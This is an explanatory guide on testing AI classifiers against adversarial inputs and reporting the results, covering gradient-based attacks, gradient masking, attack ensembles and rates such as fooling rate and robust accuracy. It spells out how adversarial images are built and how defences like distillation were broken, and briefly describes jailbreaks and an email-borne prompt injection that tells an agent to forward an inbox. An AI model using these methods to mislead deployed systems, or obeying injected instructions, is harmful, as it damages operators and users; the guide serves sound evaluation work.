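# How to Measure and Report an AI System's Adversarial Vulnerability

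## What adversarial inputs are and what an operator needs to know

An adversarial input is one designed to make an AI system give a wrong or forbidden output. It can be a photograph with slightly altered pixels, a row of figures in a credit application, or a message that gets a chatbot to write what its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers mostly call it an "adversarial example". The idea is older than today's neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces attacks of this kind on spam filters back to 2004 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to build such inputs for neural networks.

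It is more useful to define an adversarial input by the attacker's intent to mislead the model, whether or not it succeeds, so that a test can measure how often attacks work. Some definitions, including NIST's, reserve the term for inputs that do mislead the model, which makes the success rate 100% by definition.

People who test a system for such weaknesses usually give their results to an operator, the person or organisation that runs the system and is affected by its mistakes. To understand those results, an operator needs to know the basics of how a model arrives at an answer and how an attacker can change that answer.

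### From an input to a label and a score

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. An image classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, usually between 0 and 1, with one number per pixel for a grey picture and three for a colour one. A tabular classifier receives a row of a table. The network passes these numbers through its layers and produces one raw score per category, called a logit. A logit can be any number, including a negative one.

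A function called softmax then turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

softmax(zᵢ) = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₘ)

Suppose three categories have logits 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each logit gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which sum to 11.107. Dividing each power by that sum gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The model's label is the category with the highest value, and that value, 0.665, is the model confidence.

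*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the label in this way and treats the softmax output as a probability distribution, as most people in the field do by convention. The formula guarantees that the values add up to 1, but not that answers with a score of 0.665 are right two times in three. A tester has to check that match between scores and accuracy, called calibration, separately.

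Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change the result. An attacker therefore has to change the gaps so that a wrong category has the highest logit. Suppose a small change to the input moves the logits from 2, 1, 0 to 1, 3, 0. The label switches to the second category with a model confidence of 0.844, which is higher than the model's confidence in the right answer before the change.

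### One altered image

The best-known adversarial example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is a photograph of a panda with its pixel values moved up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The original and altered pictures look the same to a person. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, correctly labelled the original a panda but labelled the altered picture a gibbon. Its confidence was 57.7% for "panda" and 99.3% for "gibbon", according to KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019).

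The method behind the picture, the fast gradient sign method, is simple. During training, a quantity called the loss measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel, whether a brighter or a darker value would make the answer worse. The attacker shifts every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

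Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and x′ is the altered image. The method takes only one backward pass through the network, so it needs very little compute.

According to Goodfellow and colleagues, such a small shift matters because its effects add up across the inputs. In a linear model, a score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the score rises by 10.5, compared with a gap of 1 between the first two logits in the example above. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

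Random noise of the same size has far less effect, because the effects of its individual changes mostly cancel out. Good performance on grainy photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand an attack. These attacks can also be physical. OpenAI notes that researchers have printed adversarial images on paper, and others have misled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers.

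### Attacks on language models and agents

A language model has no fixed list of labels, so an attacker tries to change its behaviour. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it should refuse to do. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a model, uses the output to operate tools such as a web browser, and feeds the results back in. An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content that an agent reads. For example, an attacker might send an email containing an instruction for the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger.

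NIST attributes the vulnerability to prompt injection to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text that should only be read can work as a command. A jailbreak comes from the model's user, whereas a prompt injection comes from a third party and often harms the user.

### What kind of attacker

Each test measures a system's vulnerability to one simulated attacker, not its vulnerability in general. The threat model describes the goal, knowledge, access and limits that the tester assumes this attacker has.

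An attack can be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a specific label. A thief who wears printed eyeglass frames so that a face-recognition camera fails to recognize him is making an untargeted attack. If he wants the camera to take him for an employee, the attack is targeted. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions of the fast gradient sign method, which differ very little. The untargeted version steps away from the correct label, as in the formula above. The targeted version replaces y with the desired label and subtracts the step, so that the image moves towards that label.

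Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so a model that appears robust to targeted attacks may still be easy to mislead. Results also depend on which target is chosen. Carlini and Wagner attack each image three ways, aiming for the easiest wrong label, the hardest one and one picked at random.

Attackers differ in how much they know about a model and how much access they have to it. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be a label with scores or just the label. Grey-box attackers fall between the two and might know the design but not the weights. NIST recommends white-box tests for assessing the worst case and calls black-box attacks the most practical.

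Keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to mislead a classifier. An attacker can also train a substitute model, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real target.

### How much the attacker may change

A test would show nothing about a model's vulnerability if the attacker could repaint the panda as a gibbon. Testers therefore set a perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the simulated attacker may make. For images, they usually measure the change with a norm, a formula that combines many small differences into one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

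Three pixels are enough to show the difference.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | L-infinity distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | | |
| Version A | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Version B | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.069 |
| Version C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Version A changes the pixels by 0.03, 0.04 and 0, so its L2 distance is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. An L-infinity budget of 0.04 allows A and B but not C, while an L2 budget of 0.05 allows A and C but not B.

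A budget is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester states both the norm and the pixel scale. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues searched for a single pattern that would change a classifier's label on most images. They limited the pattern to an L-infinity size of 10 or an L2 size of 2,000. These figures are much larger than those in the table because their pixel values run to about 255 instead of 1. On the smaller scale, the L-infinity budget of 10 is about 0.04. Each budget was about 4% of the size of an average image in the same norm, but the pattern changed 93.7% of the VGG-F network's labels under the L-infinity budget and 87.0% under the L2 budget.

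Norms approximate what people notice, and Carlini and Wagner concede that none of them matches human perception perfectly. Norms hardly work at all for text. NIST describes a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden word but complied when the attacker drew the word with keyboard characters. The attack did not change the request's meaning, so it would have used none of a budget for changes in meaning.

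### Two things called confidence

A line in a test report such as "fooling rate 30%, confidence 95%" can mean two things. The model may have given its wrong answers an average confidence score of 0.95, or the tester may have calculated, at the usual 95% level, how far the measured 30% could be from the true rate.

The first is model confidence, which describes single answers and can be badly misleading under attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a classifier of handwritten digits, it got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) likewise finds that adversarial changes raise confidence in the wrong category. An operator who sends only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer may therefore miss these errors.

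The second describes the test. If one tester changes the label on 10 of 20 inputs and another on 1,000 of 2,000, both report 50%, but the larger test estimates the true rate much more precisely. Statisticians call the range of true rates compatible with a result a confidence interval, but the term "uncertainty interval" avoids the confusion this name causes.

### Four decisions and one percentage

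NIST says evaluations can inform decisions about how far to trust a model, but in its taxonomy it deliberately does not specify how organisations should make them. In practice, an operator has to make four such decisions.

The operator's first decision is whether to deploy the system at all. That depends on how often a plausible attacker would succeed and on clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets right. Making a model more robust often lowers its clean accuracy. The operator may then want to restrict the system's use, which requires knowing which categories, channels and tasks the failures involve.

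An operator deciding whether to buy a defence needs to know how often attacks succeed with and without it when the attacker knows it is there. Defensive distillation, for example, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner developed attacks that succeeded against it every time.

The last decision comes up after every update, when the operator has to judge whether the change made things worse.

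Evaluators often report only one number, which does not meet these needs. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, hosts a catalogue of metrics for trustworthy AI. Its entry on attack success rate, which the OECD has not vetted, defines the metric as the percentage of attempted attacks that succeed. The formula does not account for the attacker's access or budget.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that a pattern computed on VGG-F changed the network's labels for 93.7% of 50,000 images. Patterns computed on five other networks changed between 46.2% and 74.0% of its labels. These lower rates are still bad, but they are more relevant if outsiders can't access the model, so VGG-F's operator needs them as well as the 93.7% figure.

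The 93.7% figure is an average over 1,000 categories, so an operator can't use it alone to decide which uses to restrict. In another network the authors examined, GoogLeNet, the altered images mostly ended up in a few dominant categories. If VGG-F behaves the same way, human review of its dominant labels might catch much of the damage, but an operator can't identify those labels from the percentage.

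The paper also reports a defence, which was to train VGG-F further with such patterns added to about half of the training images. A fresh pattern computed against the retrained network had a fooling rate of 76.2%, lower than before. The retrained network also made slightly more errors on unaltered images, which the fooling rate does not measure. After a second round of this training, the fooling rate was 80.0%.

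The second round may have made the network worse, or the search may have happened to find a more effective pattern. With 50,000 images, chance in the choice of images can hardly explain a gap of 3.8 points. But the search finds a different pattern each time the images come in a different order, so the operator would need to run it several times on each version of the network to tell which explanation is right.

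## Choosing the attacker, the test inputs and the attacks

Carlini and Wagner ran the fast gradient sign method on 1,000 photographs that an image classifier called Inception v3 had labelled correctly. The attack succeeded on every photograph when any wrong label would do, but on only 2% when it had to produce a particular wrong label picked at random. It never succeeded when the target was the least likely label. An operator therefore learns very little from a success rate without knowing the attacker's goal. The attacker's access, the budget, the number of queries, the sample of inputs and the set of attacks matter just as much, and a tester has to settle them all before the first attack.

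In a hypothetical example, an online marketplace uses an image classifier to sort sellers' photographs into ten product categories. Some categories have stricter checks than others, so a seller may gain by altering a photograph until the classifier puts the goods in the wrong category. The marketplace hires a tester to attack 1,000 photographs.

### Goal, access and limits

The attacker's goal determines which wrong labels count as a success. If every wrong label costs the marketplace money, the tester should run untargeted attacks, which give the higher success rate. If only a few mistakes are expensive, the tester should also run attacks that target those mistakes, because an untargeted attack stops at the first wrong label it finds, which may be harmless.

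Which attacks are possible depends on the attacker's access to the model. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024), in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, sort attacks by the information they use. Gradient-based attacks need access to the model's internals, score-based attacks need the scores it returns, and decision-based attacks need only the label. Sellers see only the category assigned to their goods, so decision-based attacks fit their level of access. Since keeping the weights secret gives only limited protection, the tester should also run white-box attacks and report the rates for the two kinds of attack separately.

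The choice of norm for the budget can greatly change how classifiers rank. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 20 defended classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The classifier that held up best against L-infinity attacks ranked in the bottom half under each of the three other norms. Its developers had trained it against L-infinity attacks, so a tester who used only that norm would have reported its most flattering result. The marketplace's sellers can also crop a photograph or put a sticker on the goods. Small norm budgets don't cover these changes, so they need separate attacks.

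The number of queries is another limit. A query is one pass through the model, either forwards to get an answer or backwards to get a gradient. Counting an attack's steps instead can mislead, as Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench*, a large comparison of attacks. Some attacks use two queries per step, and others restart several times or tune their own settings along the way.

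The number of queries to allow depends on what the operator wants to know. If the marketplace accepts 50 photographs a day from each account, a seller with ten accounts can make 1,000 queries in two days, and the tester can base the limit on that. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* for giving the attacker a great deal of computing power when the aim is to find out whether a defence works at all. They would not call a defence secure in any deep sense if a cluster of ordinary processors could break it in a day. For language models, the limit is often the number of attempts at each goal.

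A complete threat model can be short and still tell the reader what a study's success rates refer to. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker uses a pop-up and a landing page to make a web-browsing agent carry out a certain action. If the defence raises alarms, the action counts only if it comes before the first alarm. A non-adaptive attacker doesn't know the defence and uses a fixed pop-up and page. An adaptive attacker can query the defended agent as a black box for up to ten rounds and refine the attack.

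### The sample of inputs

The 1,000 photographs should come from sellers' actual uploads, not from the classifier's training images, on which it probably does better than usual. Carlini and Wagner took the first 1,000 test images from each of two standard collections, which makes a test easy to repeat. An operator's own files may be sorted by date or product, so a random draw is safer. The tester should draw the photographs before running any attack and keep the same set for later tests.

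The classifier will mislabel some of these photographs before anyone alters them, so an untargeted attack will count as successful on those without changing a pixel. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier has 80% accuracy, the attacker starts with success on 20% of the images, and for Inception v3 they used only images it had labelled correctly. Using only correctly labelled images suits a comparison of attacks, but an operator also has to deal with the ordinary errors. The tester does better to keep all 1,000 photographs and record each one's label before and after the attack, because an operator can calculate any rate they might want from that record.

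A random sample may contain too few examples of a rare category to give a useful rate for it. If medicines make up 2% of uploads, for example, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 20. The tester can draw more medicines and report them separately, but mixing them into the main sample would distort the overall rate.

### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack gives the tester an altered photograph that anyone can feed to the classifier to reproduce the error, but a failed attack shows only that this particular search found nothing. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what a better attacker, with the same access and limits, could achieve on the same inputs. If the tester reports 12%, such an attacker might get anything from 12% to 100%. Scionis and colleagues describe the problem using robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still labels correctly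 under attack. A high value can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and the tester can't tell which from the value alone.

The alternative is to prove mathematically that no change within the budget can alter the label. Carlini and Wagner describe this as sound but much harder, and all the attempts they knew of in 2016 relied on approximations.

Bad results are easier to trust than good ones. In one comparison by Scionis and colleagues, a defended classifier had a robust accuracy of 36.0% after a search with 4,000 queries per image, while another still had 66.7% after 12,000. More searching could not have raised the 36.0%, so a buyer could have rejected that classifier after a third as many queries. If the shorter search had given the higher figure, the buyer would have had to keep searching.

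Defensive distillation is the best-known case of a weak attack making a defence look strong. The method trains a network with a modified softmax, which divides every logit by a number called the temperature. It then uses that network's scores as the training labels for a second network of the same shape, again with the modified softmax, and runs the second network with the ordinary softmax. The success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. On handwritten digits, it also fell steadily as the temperature rose, from 24% at a temperature of 5 to 0.5% at 100, which made the defence look even more convincing.

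Carlini and Wagner found that most of the older attacks failed because the gradient they followed was zero, rather than because the network was robust. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to produce logits about 100 times larger than normal. Suppose the logits would otherwise have been 2, 1 and 0, which gives a confidence of 0.665. Without the division, logits of 200, 100 and 0 give a confidence so close to 1 (the difference is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴) that a computer stores it as exactly 1. The loss is then 0 and stays at 0 when a pixel changes slightly, so the gradient of the loss or of the scores gives these attacks no direction to follow.

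Carlini and Wagner's attacks worked directly on the logits, using the gap between the target's logit and the highest of the others. That gap still responds to small changes in the image when the softmax scores no longer do. The attacks succeeded on every image. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 change needed to reach a randomly chosen label was 0.60 with the defence and 0.33 without it. On handwritten digits it was 2.2 with the defence and 1.76 without it, and raising the temperature did not increase the change needed. The defence therefore forced attackers to alter the images more but stopped none of the attacks, whereas the earlier success rate of 0.5% had suggested that it stopped nearly all of them.

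### Projected gradient descent and masked gradients

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial inputs still exist. It can result from rounding, from random noise that a defence adds, or from a step such as image compression through which a gradient can't be calculated. To recognise gradient masking, a tester needs to know how a normal gradient-based attack behaves.

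The standard one is projected gradient descent. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, describe it as the fast gradient sign method repeated in small steps from a random start:

1. Move each pixel of the original image by a random amount between −ε and ε, where ε is the L-infinity budget.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss for the image as it now is.
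3. Move each pixel by a small step, α, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the edge of the budget. Keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the label changes or the queries run out.

Steps 2 to 4 correspond to this formula, in which "clip" stands for step 4:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₜ, y)))

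Suppose a pixel has an original value of 0.50, ε is 0.03 and α is 0.01. The random start moves it to 0.515. If a brighter value raises the loss, the next two steps take it to 0.525 and then 0.535, which step 4 reduces to 0.53. By then the other pixels have changed too, and a darker value may now raise the loss, in which case the pixel goes back to 0.52. A one-step attack can't make this correction. In Carlini and Wagner's test on Inception v3, the one-step method reached a random target label on 2% of photographs, while a repeated version without the random start reached it on 99%.

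The random start matters because a search can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss. Testers often run the search several times from different starting points and count the attack on an input as successful if any run succeeds.

Three results should make a tester suspect masked gradients:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one with the same budget. Small steps with a fresh gradient each time should find at least as much as one large step, unless the gradients are misleading.
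- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the extra information must have sent the search the wrong way.
- The success rate stays below 100% with an unlimited budget. An attacker with no limit could replace the photograph with one from another category, so a failure here is a failure of the search.

The last sign can also point to a faulty attack. To check that they had applied each attack correctly, Cinà and colleagues recorded its success rate with no limit on the change to the input. On CIFAR-10, one library's version of an attack called BB reached only 38% to 43%, depending on the norm, while most of the others got above 94%.

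A tester who sees any of these signs needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Such an attack can be simple. Against defensive distillation, dividing the logits by the temperature before the softmax was enough to make one of the older attacks work again. There is no general method, though, since the same change did nothing for the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. They also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients, by building images that an ordinary network misclassified with high confidence.

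Adaptive attacks are worth trying even without a warning sign. Nasr and colleagues used them on 12 defences for language models, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12.

### Combining attacks input by input

Suppose the tester runs three attacks on the marketplace's 1,000 photographs. Attack A changes the label of 400, attack B of 350 and attack C of 300. The tester should count a photograph as fooled if at least one attack changes its label, because an attacker can try all three and needs only one to work. The average success rate, 35%, and the best single attack's rate, 40%, are both too low.

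| Attacks that change the label | Photographs |
|---|---|
| A only | 130 |
| B only | 90 |
| C only | 80 |
| A and B | 100 |
| A and C | 60 |
| B and C | 50 |
| A, B and C | 110 |
| None | 380 |

Together the attacks fool 620 photographs, or 62%. With the same three separate rates, the combined rate could have been anywhere from 40%, if B and C fooled only photographs that A also fools, to 100%, if the attacks overlapped as little as possible. The tester therefore has to keep the result of every attack on every photograph. The 62% applies to an attacker with enough queries to run all three attacks, so the report should also add up the attacks' queries.

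AutoAttack, the most widely used set of attacks for image classifiers, combines results in this way. Croce and Hein (2020), who introduced it in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, give two reasons for using several different attacks. Some classifiers defeat one attack almost completely but not the others, and attacks with similar success rates on a classifier may succeed on different images. AutoAttack has four parts:

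- APGD-CE is projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. It uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- APGD-DLR is the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
- FAB looks for the nearest point at which the label changes and keeps pulling the image back towards the original.
- Square Attack changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs the model's scores but no gradients.

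The difference of logits ratio is the correct label's logit minus the highest other logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, then negated. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first label correct, it is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. It is also −0.5 for logits of 200, 100 and 0, so inflated logits like those produced by defensive distillation don't flatten it. Square Attack is useful when the gradients themselves are unreliable.

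Croce and Hein fixed all of AutoAttack's settings in advance, so testers have less room for mistakes, but AutoAttack doesn't adapt to the defence. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, therefore lists both each classifier's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the best-known value from any evaluation.

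Newer sets of attacks sometimes fool a classifier on more images than AutoAttack does. On one defended classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Scionis and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 20.3% with AutoAttack and 15.5% with their own set under the same L2 budget. Their set was allowed 12,000 queries per image and AutoAttack used about 2,200, but their set had already lowered accuracy to 16.8% with 4,000. Under L-infinity budgets, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on average. All the attacks in the newer set rely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the set measures robustness inaccurately for defences that mask gradients. A tester who has the compute for both sets should run both and combine the results image by image.

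Dropping attacks that duplicate one another would save money. Puccetti and colleagues looked for duplicates among 12 attacks by grouping those that alter images in similar ways. Most of the attacks did not fall into usable groups, and they concluded that testing with fewer weakens the result. They used only 100 images, but a much larger study supports their conclusion. Sheatsley and colleagues took known attacks apart and recombined the pieces into 576 attacks, which they compared on seven datasets. The best attack depended on the data, the threat model and whether the model had a defence. A ranking of attacks on photographs is therefore a poor guide to which attacks will work best on other data, such as a table of credit applications.

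### The same attack in different software

Even the name of an attack doesn't specify exactly what the tester ran. For AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, from six public libraries and from the attacks' original authors. They ran these on five CIFAR-10 classifiers and then, without some of the weaker implementations, on four ImageNet classifiers. Each attack could make up to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

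To score the attacks, they recorded the smallest successful change that any attack had found for each image. They then measured how close each implementation came to this best-known result across the full range of budgets. They call this score optimality, and an attack scores 100% if no other attack found a smaller change for any image.

On CIFAR-10, under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the original code for APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored 26%. ART's version started from five random points instead of one and used up its queries before trying the smaller budgets.

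The original code isn't always the better choice. On ImageNet, under L2 budgets, APGD scored 36.2% in the original version and 95.9% in the AdvLib library. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original uses cross-entropy loss by default, while AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio.

A tester could easily miss a gap of this size. With no limit on the change, ART's version of APGD succeeded on 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images and the original on 100%, so the unlimited-budget check would have raised little suspicion. The weakness shows only at small budgets, the ones that matter in a test. The study also found five programming errors, some of which were more obvious because they made attacks crash.

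*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of this work, advises practitioners to audit an attack's code before relying on it. Most operators cannot do that themselves, but they can ask the tester for the library, its version, the loss, the number of restarts and the query limit. They can also ask the tester to run the same code on a public model with published results. An attack success rate well below the published one would show that the implementation is weak.

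The tester should also check that the attacks ran for long enough. A checklist that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019 includes this, along with using adaptive and diverse attacks, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). A simple test is to double the number of steps. If the attack success rate rises from 62% to 70%, for example, the first run was too short, and the tester should keep doubling until the rate stops rising.

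## Calculating the fooling rate of a classifier

Once the attacks have run long enough, the tester has three labels for each photograph: the correct label, the classifier's label before the attack and its label under attack. The usual rates differ in which labels they compare and which photographs they count, so a single test can produce figures several percentage points apart. Software developers also use the same name for different rates.

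### The original definition

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues defined the fooling rate for universal perturbations, such as the one they used on VGG-F. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker has to search for only once and can then use on new images.

If C(x) is the classifier's label for image x, and v is the pattern, the fooling rate over N images is:

fooling rate = (number of images for which C(x + v) ≠ C(x)) / N

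For attacks that calculate a separate change for each image, the altered image x′ takes the place of x + v.

The search for the pattern has five steps:

1. Start with a pattern of zeros.
2. Add the current pattern to an image. If the label changes, go on to the next image.
3. If the label stays the same, find the smallest further change that would alter it, and add that change to the pattern.
4. If the pattern now exceeds the perturbation budget, bring it back to the edge of the budget.
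5. Go through the images again until the fooling rate reaches a chosen target.

Neither these steps nor the fooling rate requires the correct labels, so an operator can calculate the rate on thousands of uploads that nobody has labelled by hand.

The tester should measure the fooling rate on images that were not used in the search. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues searched with 10,000 images and found only a small difference between the rates on those images and on new ones. Under an L2 budget, their pattern for the VGG-19 network changed the label on 86.9% of the search images and 84.5% of 50,000 others. A pattern found with only 500 images still changed GoogLeNet's label on more than 30% of the 50,000.

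The fooling rate doesn't depend on the correct label, so a useless classifier can get a perfect score. A classifier that labels every photograph "shoes" has a fooling rate of 0%, since no attack can change its answer.

### Five rates from one test

Suppose the marketplace's classifier labels 900 of the 1,000 photographs correctly before the attack. The tester lengthened the attacks until they stopped finding more errors, and kept one altered version of each photograph. The attacks were set up to change each label to any other label, so they happened to correct a few that the classifier had got wrong.

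| Label before the attack | Label under attack | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 270 |
| Right | Wrong | 630 |
| Wrong | The same wrong label | 60 |
| Wrong | Another wrong label | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | 10 |

These counts give five rates:

| Rate | Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling rate | inputs whose label changes / all inputs | (630 + 30 + 10) / 1,000 | 67.0% |
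| Misclassification ratio | inputs wrong under attack / all attacked inputs | (630 + 60 + 30) / 1,000 | 72.0% |
| Attack success rate | inputs that go from right to wrong / inputs right before the attack | 630 / 900 | 70.0% |
| Robust accuracy | inputs right under attack / all inputs | (270 + 10) / 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Accuracy drop | clean accuracy − robust accuracy | 90.0% − 28.0% | 62.0 points |

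The fooling rate is 5 points lower than the misclassification ratio. The 60 photographs that kept the same wrong label count only toward the misclassification ratio, and the 10 whose labels became correct count only toward the fooling rate, so the difference is (60 − 10) / 1,000.

The fooling rate, misclassification ratio and attack success rate would all be the same if the classifier had labelled every photograph correctly before the attack, as in studies that attack only images the classifier already gets right. An operator who compares a published fooling rate with one from a random sample of uploads needs to check whether the study limited its sample in this way.

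Robust accuracy can be calculated in two ways. The 28.0% counts as correct the 10 photographs that the classifier got right only under attack, but a seller who wanted a wrong category would have uploaded those photographs unaltered. If every photograph that began wrong counts as wrong, robust accuracy is 270 / 1,000 = 27.0% and the accuracy drop is 63.0 points. This stricter figure equals clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate), here 0.9 × 0.3. It suits a worst-case test, while the 28.0% suits a change that affects every input alike, such as a pattern on a camera lens, because the attacker can't leave some images unaltered.

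An operator who wants to know how easily an attacker can change the classifier's answers, or who has no correct labels, needs the fooling rate. The attack success rate is best for comparing attacks on one classifier, since it excludes errors the classifier makes without an attack. For deciding whether to deploy the classifier, robust accuracy is the measure to use, since it includes those errors. The misclassification ratio gives the same information, since it is 100% minus robust accuracy, here 100% − 28.0% = 72.0%. The accuracy drop measures how much the attack lowers accuracy.

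Both the attack success rate and the accuracy drop can make a poor classifier look better than it is. Suppose a second classifier labels only 600 photographs correctly, and the attacks make it mislabel 330 of those. Its attack success rate is 55.0%, compared with 70.0% for the first classifier, and its accuracy drop under the strict count is 33.0 points instead of 63.0. Yet each classifier correctly labels 270 photographs with or without the attack, and the second makes four times as many mistakes on unattacked photographs.

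All five rates are for the case where someone attacks every photograph. If attackers sent 10% of the uploads, and their goods were similar to everyone else's, the classifier would mislabel 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 72% = 16.2% of all uploads. The operator usually has to guess the attackers' share, so repeating the calculation with a few different values is worthwhile.

### When the classifier gives everything the same label

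*Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) tested universal perturbations on chest X-rays, half of them normal and half showing pneumonia. Under an L2 budget, the fooling rate was 81.7% for the Inception v3 network and 49.8% for VGG16. Under attack, VGG16 labelled most of the X-rays as pneumonia, whatever they showed. About half already had that label before the attack, so their labels did not change, and the lower fooling rate makes VGG16 look more robust than it was. When two labels are equally common, a fooling rate near 50% can mean that the classifier's answers have become useless.

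The same effect can make a defence look better than it is. After five rounds of retraining on altered X-rays, the fooling rate for Inception v3 fell from 81.7% to 46.7%. By then, however, the network labelled most of the attacked X-rays as normal, which is a dangerous mistake when the patient has pneumonia.

A tester can see which mistakes make up the fooling rate with a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each correct label and a column for each label the classifier gave. Hirano and colleagues divided each row by its total, so that rare diseases are as easy to see as common ones. On retinal scans, retraining lowered the fooling rate from 70.2% to 13.1%, but the matrix showed that the classifier still labeled about 40% of the healthy scans as one particular disease. Healthy scans made up a quarter of the test set, so this mistake accounts for about 10 of the remaining 13.1 percentage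 points.

If the matrix is too large to print, the tester can report the error rate of the worst-performing category under attack. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) calculates this measure directly from the confusion matrix. For the marketplace, this figure would show whether a tolerable overall rate hides a category where almost every attack works.

### Targeted attacks

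The simplest rate for a targeted attack is the share of all attacked inputs that end up with the target label:

targeted success rate = (number of inputs for which C(x′) = target) / N

Hirano and colleagues use this formula and point out that the rate is above zero even without an attack, because the classifier gives some inputs the target label anyway. About two thirds of their skin lesion photographs showed ordinary moles. When they attacked Inception v3 with moles as the target, it gave that label to 93.3% of the photographs, compared with 65.6% under random noise of the same size. With melanoma as the target, the figures were 94.4% and 12.2%. The first attack therefore raised the target's share by 28 percentage points over random noise and the second by 82, even though the rates under attack were nearly equal.

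To avoid this problem, the tester can count only inputs that the attack has to move:

targeted attack success rate = (inputs moved from the right label to the target) / (inputs the classifier first got right whose correct label is not the target)

A rough version of this calculation is possible from the published figures, using the noise results in place of the labels before the attack. If every photograph already labeled as a mole kept that label, the attack changed the labels of (93.3 − 65.6) / (100 − 65.6) = 80.5% of the others to mole. For melanoma, the same calculation gives 93.6%.

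The tester should also record which class the classifier assigned in each unsuccessful targeted attack. If a seller tries to pass off a medicine as cosmetics and the classifier labels it food, the targeted attack has failed, but the medicine has still avoided the stricter checks for medicines.

### The same name in different software

HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for an open-source testing library, distinguishes "robust" performance, measured on all samples, from "adversarial" performance, measured only on samples the model classified correctly before the attack. In the marketplace example, the robust accuracy is 280 / 1,000 = 28.0% and the adversarial accuracy is 270 / 900 = 30.0%. HEART's *Glossary* repeats this distinction but also has a second entry for robust accuracy that doesn't specify the denominator. An operator who saw 28.0% in one report and 30.0% in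 the next might think the classifier had improved.

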